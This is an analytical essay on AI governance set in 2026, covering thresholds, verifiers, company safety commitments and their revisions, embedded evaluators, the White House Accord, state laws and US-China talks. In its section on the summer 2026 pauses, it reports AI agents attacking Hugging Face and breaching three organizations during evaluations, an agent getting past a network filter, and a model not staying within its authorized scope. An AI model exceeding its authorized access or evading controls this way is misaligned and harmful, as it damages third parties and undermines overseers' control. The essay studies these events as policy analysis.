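California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This process is slower than the one in the American executive order of October 2023, which let the Commerce Department quickly update its reporting threshold, also 10²⁶ operations. But the law is harder to undo than the order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

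Officials will also face pressure to move a threshold in both directions. As training runs grow, more developers exceed it and ask officials to raise it. As algorithms improve, models below it become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. A formula, such as halving the threshold every year, could limit lobbyists' influence on the decision. But if the compute needed for a given capability halved every six months, the threshold would need to fall to a sixteenth of its original level after two years, and the formula would have cut it only to a quarter.

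A capability trigger avoids this guess. An obligation begins, without a vote, when tests show that a model can do something specific, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, however much compute the training took. But the developer learns whether a model has that capability only after training it. Suppose capability on some scale doubles every six months and the developer tests every three. A model could then be 41 percent past the dangerous level by the next test, so the trigger should be at about 71 percent of that level. A developer that runs its own tests can also make little effort to bring out its model's capabilities. And if it wrote the trigger itself, it can rewrite it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their frameworks.

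A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the developer or operator. Britain adopted the method for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator must accept an operator's safety case before the installation can operate, and the operator must review it thoroughly at least every five years. For AI, this method can restrain capabilities that nobody foresaw, because a developer that can't explain why a surprising new model is safe doesn't get permission. But each case is different, so rivals can't easily tell whether a reviewer has held everyone to the same standard. An agreement between developers would therefore need one reviewer that all of them accepted, or at least published reasons for every decision.

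For a scheduled review, the most important choice is what happens if the parties can't agree. Suppose four of five developers want to lower a compute ceiling, the fifth wants to race, and changes need unanimity. If the limit lapses without a decision, the fifth developer can end it by refusing every proposal. If the old ceiling continues, the fifth still gets part of what it wants, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute every year. The parties could instead agree that the ceiling falls automatically unless a large majority votes to stop it. Refusing to vote then gains the fifth developer nothing. The automatic cut could be too deep in a year of slow progress and drive members out, so the majority needs the power to stop it quickly. The intervals between reviews should also get shorter if, as in Gan's game, the time to answer a breach is shrinking.

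Competing private regulators could update their tests faster than a government. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* proposes "Independent Verification Organizations" that compete for government licenses. The government would set the required outcomes, for example on biological risk or self-replicating AI, and the verifiers would design and run the tests. The government could revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. To reward developers that submit to verification, a bill in Ohio would let courts presume that those developers took reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise. Insurers could also charge verified developers less, and public buyers could require verification.

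Competition could also help developers find a verifier that makes mistakes in their favor. If each of five verifiers has an independent 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe model, a developer that can try all five has a 41 percent chance of getting it passed. The government could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random or publishing every failed attempt. Hadfield and Freedman rely on the government's power to revoke licenses. They argue that companies governing themselves have a conflict of interest and face no real enforcement beyond harm to their reputation.

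Their proposal therefore works best inside one country, where a government has authority over the developers. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that governments could also accept verification by an organization licensed anywhere in a trusted network. Between the United States and China, each side would probably license its own verifiers, and neither could revoke the other's licenses. A jointly appointed verifier would avoid that problem, but either government could still stop admitting it, and the other would then have to decide whether to keep observing the limit.

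## What voluntary commitments by AI companies have shown

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, and their record can now be compared with the theory. Four questions help in judging each promise: whether the company had to give up anything at the time to keep it, whether outsiders could have seen a breach, what the company lost after any breach, and whether it would have behaved the same way without the promise. A company can keep every promise and still fail on the last question if it promised only what it would have done anyway, as governments do when they sign shallow treaties.

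### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made safety commitments at the White House. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* reported that these were non-binding and covered only future models more powerful than those then available. Many of the promises required little new work because large developers already tested their models before release. Protecting model weights from theft was more demanding, since strong security is expensive and slows researchers down.

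Nine more companies had signed by mid-2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving points for behavior that each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

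A score of zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether security was good or poor, since a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero. In the compliance condition, the detection lag for this promise is therefore the time it takes for a theft to become public. The commitments also set no penalty for a company that scored badly.

Companies promised more in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, saying that companies had committed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks. Keeping that commitment could mean giving up a very profitable model. But each company decides for itself how much risk is too much, so it can avoid that sacrifice by setting a high threshold.

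The 16 original signatories, and four that joined later, also promised to publish their safety frameworks. METR's survey found twelve published frameworks in 2025. Publication is about the easiest thing for an outsider to check, but the companies that hadn't published a framework faced no visible consequences.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was less clear-cut. Google released the model in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. They disagreed about what the commitments required for an experimental release, and nobody was responsible for settling the question.

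Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Others must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. In these cases, researchers and parliamentarians observed some of the conduct and demanded some justification, but nobody imposed consequences. Rost includes voluntary commitments in a comparison of six governance arrangements because they govern the most capable systems in practice. He cautions that his sample can't show whether more capable systems are inherently harder to govern or whether the arrangements covering them are badly designed.

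### Two companies rewrite their own rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous its capabilities are. In April 2025 the company added a clause that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's stated reason is that its own safeguards achieve less once a rival's unsafe release has raised the danger to everyone.

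The clause is partly a threat to relax safeguards if a rival does. A developer that hoped to gain customers by skipping safeguards might hesitate if it expected OpenAI to skip some soon too. The threat is mild because OpenAI promises to stay more careful than the rival, so the rival would keep part of its advantage. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the level of safeguards for the industry, with the others slightly above it.

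It also works as an escape clause that requires a public admission. This is better than a secret exception, since rivals and officials learn that the rule has changed. But the requirement deters OpenAI only as much as the admission would embarrass it, and OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions have been met.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. By October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower those requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic would now delay development over catastrophic risk only if it also had a significant lead.

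Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that a company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone, and that judging whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved hard. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. It also requires regular public reports on risk.

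This is what the theory predicts for a promise that places no obligations on rivals. However patient a firm is, it doesn't benefit from holding back alone unless its rival responds with restraint. The pledge was easy to keep while Anthropic's safeguards exceeded what its models required, and Anthropic rewrote it once a pause looked like a real possibility. The company changed the rule openly and gave reasons, which is better for trust than a hidden breach but leaves outsiders just as unprotected.

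Anthropic's reasons are also respectable. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports its point about pausing alone, except when the hazard is very high. In the model's pacing equilibrium, however, the leader slows down until the follower catches up. Anthropic's new rule doesn't require the company to give up its lead, and if two developers followed the rule and each believed the other was ahead, neither would ever pause.

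### Why developers paused in the summer of 2026

Events between July and September 2026 seem to contradict this. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured evaluations. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

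OpenAI described its August decisions in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the shelved release.

| What the company did | What came before | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to deploy | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
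| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this kind | The Hugging Face attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments | Its models' breaches of three organizations | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
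| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | No new date |

Some of these decisions required commercial sacrifice. Six days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI was reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it was holding back a new model while its main rival had one to sell. The August pauses required less sacrifice, since OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

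Whether the pauses support the theory depends on why the companies made them. Concern about safety is a plausible motive, and a written commitment may have mattered in one case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model that reaches its highest risk level, Critical. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach this level and had paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls, as a reader of the framework would have expected. However, Axios reported later that month that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules.

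Liability gave OpenAI another reason to stop. In November, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit came after the pauses, so it can't have caused them, but the company's lawyers could surely see in July that attacking another firm's computers might get it sued. OpenAI also had a security reason to stop, since an agent that can get past a network filter may also damage its developer's own systems.

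Reputation and government pressure are harder to separate. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, when the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry. The Press Trust of India attributed OpenAI's September pause to the 20 September incident, which OpenAI had discovered itself. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier. Government pressure was also mixed, since President Trump publicly opposed slowing down.

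The shelved release also has a commercial explanation. Customers who give an agent access to their files and accounts need it to stay within its instructions, so a model that doesn't is a bad product even if its developer isn't worried about catastrophe.

None of these motives depends on what rivals do. Suppose a short pause costs a developer $1 million, and without it there is a 5 percent chance of another incident costing $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The pause saves $1.5 million on average, so the developer gains by stopping even if every rival continues. If rivals used the time to take customers worth another $1 million, the pause would cost $2 million, more than it saves. A pause after a developer's own accident is therefore weak evidence that it would keep a limit that let a rival overtake it.

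OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after failures of their own systems, and neither presented its pause as a response to the other's. The evidence for self-enforcement would be stronger if a developer had paused without an incident because its rival had paused, or resumed because its rival had resumed. The summer's pauses show that developers can stop large training runs at short notice and restart them, which critics of a pause sometimes doubt. They also suggest that accidents now harm a developer's own interests enough to make it hold back for a few weeks.

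### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that began the September debate over pacing, appeared on the 12th, in the middle of these events. Amodei expected progress to still seem fast under his proposal. It has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its own commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.
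- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, which is quite a different proposal. Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden progress suggests that longer delays before release can make secret racing more attractive.

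Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a possible share offering. Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. The motive matters less here than the structure of the offer, because a company that profits from looking responsible still has a reason to keep its promise, as long as people can see whether it does.

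Amodei would admit evaluators even if no other company did, which is the less demanding part of the plan. He would limit the speed of development only together with other companies, and only if this did not let China overtake the United States and its allies. This order is sensible because evaluators who are free to tell outsiders what they find would shorten the detection lag and make a later limit much easier to enforce.

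Amodei thinks that slowing down enough to gain a year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But he doesn't say how fast companies should go, and neither did Altman in his reply to the essay, so a rival that wanted to match Anthropic's restraint wouldn't know what pace to keep.

### What the evaluators received

Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after the essay, that it had begun giving METR access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge.

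CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms of METR's access at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the closest counterpart at OpenAI with published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data and records that bear on four agreed questions |
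| Main restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and OpenAI has to be involved before a substantive talk with staff it has not approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
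| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

The other projects are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behavior such as deception. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test its monitoring. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. At Anthropic, the biosecurity group SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish.

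Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. He notes that the company presented the assessments as part of its obligations under the White House Accord, a later and weaker agreement, without mentioning the September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also criticized the arrangement in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees.

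OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. This last arrangement gives OpenAI a good deal of control, because Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still report the refusal.

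Staff have reason to be careful about such conversations. OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The report doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so the dismissals are weak evidence of retaliation. But employees will probably remember them when deciding whether to speak frankly to an assessor.

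Anthropic's arrangement also has gaps. The company itself chose METR. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks. The public dispute may have improved the terms, although the timing alone can't prove it.

OpenAI's reply to Anthropic was therefore a partial match, and Anthropic could do little to insist on more. Anthropic had promised access without conditions, and the phrase "employee-like access" had no agreed meaning. Threatening to send METR away would have put little pressure on OpenAI, which loses nothing when a rival's evaluators leave. For the same reason, a company has little leverage when it offers to admit evaluators if its rival does the same. Anthropic could have set out its terms in advance and offered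 a joint announcement once OpenAI accepted them, which would have made any difference between their commitments obvious on the first day.

Pressure on developers to match one another has to come from other people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage on how good practices spread, in which Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Under the compliance condition, recruits who do this raise the payoff from keeping a rule.

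Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. The recruiting mechanism probably works best for practices that candidates can see and that require little sacrifice from the company. A researcher may choose the company with better evaluators, but it is less clear that they would choose one with older models and less computing power.

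The assessments announced so far examine alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and could help detect broken promises on those subjects sooner. Evaluators cannot yet check compliance with a limit on the pace of development, because the conditional part of Amodei's plan, which would slow development, still has no agreed text.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it is voluntary. It contains four layers of control:

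1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevents them from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

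The signatories say they are committed to these steps whether or not the law requires them, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or single testing method, though they will meet to develop standards.

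The administration met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. These dates let journalists check a promise that was previously vague, for example by finding out whether each company has named an auditor by 31 December.

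The deadlines reveal much less about quality, because a company could meet them in full by hiring a friendly auditor and showing it very little. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let in outside evaluators before the December meeting, so the requirement may change nothing for them. It could demand more of companies that had not begun such work.

The Accord's published terms don't specify any consequence for a company that misses a date. Trump called the Accord morally binding. The main deterrent is probably the prospect of a law, which would apply to all six companies even if only one misbehaved. That gives the other five a reason to care about the offender's conduct, but only if they expect the government to act.

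They have grounds for doubt. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine powerful models before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Trump delayed signing after the industry objected, and the final order allowed 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a turn toward self-policing, and adds that a new federal task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October. That makes the report due around the start of February, just after the Accord's last deadline. If the task force named companies that had fallen short and recommended a law, the threat would become more believable.

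The penalty needed to support the Accord as it stands is small. Suppose its controls cost a developer 1 percent of its earnings, and outsiders need four quarters to discover that it has dropped them. With a discount factor of 0.95, the formula used earlier gives a required penalty of about 5 percent of one quarter's earnings. Losing a single large government contract might be enough. The federal government would lose little by carrying out a threat to withdraw one, because it could buy from another signatory.

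The signatories would also have to learn about a breach. At present each company picks its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. The signatories could instead agree that every auditor will answer the same short list of questions on the same day and publish the answers, including a list of what the company refused to show. Each developer would then know that its rivals had seen the same reports, which it can't know from a confidential briefing to its own board. Another signatory could choose each company's auditor, or the signatories could draw one by lot from qualified firms.

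Even a well-enforced Accord would not slow the race, as Gan observed. If the signatories added a speed limit, the necessary penalty would rise to about nine months of a developer's earnings under the base example's payoffs, and to more than three years of earnings if the temptation payoff jumped from 5 to 12. No government contract is likely to be worth that much to a leading developer. The Accord's controls could become self-enforcing fairly soon, but the same penalties would be too small to enforce a speed limit.

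### Laws as an outside backstop

Legislatures can impose the penalties that the companies' own promises lack. The next table compares three laws, and its last column assumes a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion.

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | What it means to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable models, and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, or 15 million euros if that is higher | 1.8 billion dollars |
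| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | 1 million dollars per violation | 9 minutes of revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations | 26 minutes of revenue |

If discovery takes four quarters and the fine is certain, the European maximum deters a breach that gains the developer up to about 395 million dollars a quarter. The larger of New York's fines deters one that gains up to about 660,000 dollars a quarter. The New York fine may be enough to make a company file its reports on time, but it would hardly make one give up a profitable model. A violation could also lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, which may cost the company more than the fine.

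The European Commission can also sanction a developer by restricting its model or having it withdrawn from the European market. This could cost a developer with many European customers far more than 1.8 billion dollars. But a developer that uses a new model only inside its own American offices has no European sales of that model to lose.

The two state laws require a developer to follow its own published framework, so breaking a voluntary commitment can bring an outside penalty. But the developer still writes the framework and can revise it. California requires the developer to publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its February 2026 revision under such a law, as long as it explained the change.

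This gives companies a reason to promise less, because they risk a fine for falling short of a strict framework but not for writing a loose one. The law may therefore produce better compliance with weaker rules unless legislators also set a minimum standard. Amodei's November essay proposes principles that he regards as a minimum for legislation, and he opposes broad federal preemption of state laws. A common minimum would help a developer that wants to be careful, because its rivals would have to pay for the same precautions.

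### Talks between the United States and China

No law of this kind binds both leading AI powers. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance.

The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. Axios reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. They announced no limit on training or computing power, and no inspections.

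An incident channel requires little of either government, neither would gain much by abandoning it, and it could prevent a serious mistake. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick explanation could stop them from retaliating if they believed it. They would have more reason to believe it if an independent evaluator could confirm it from the developer's records, but neither government has agreed to accept the findings of an evaluator working in the other's country.
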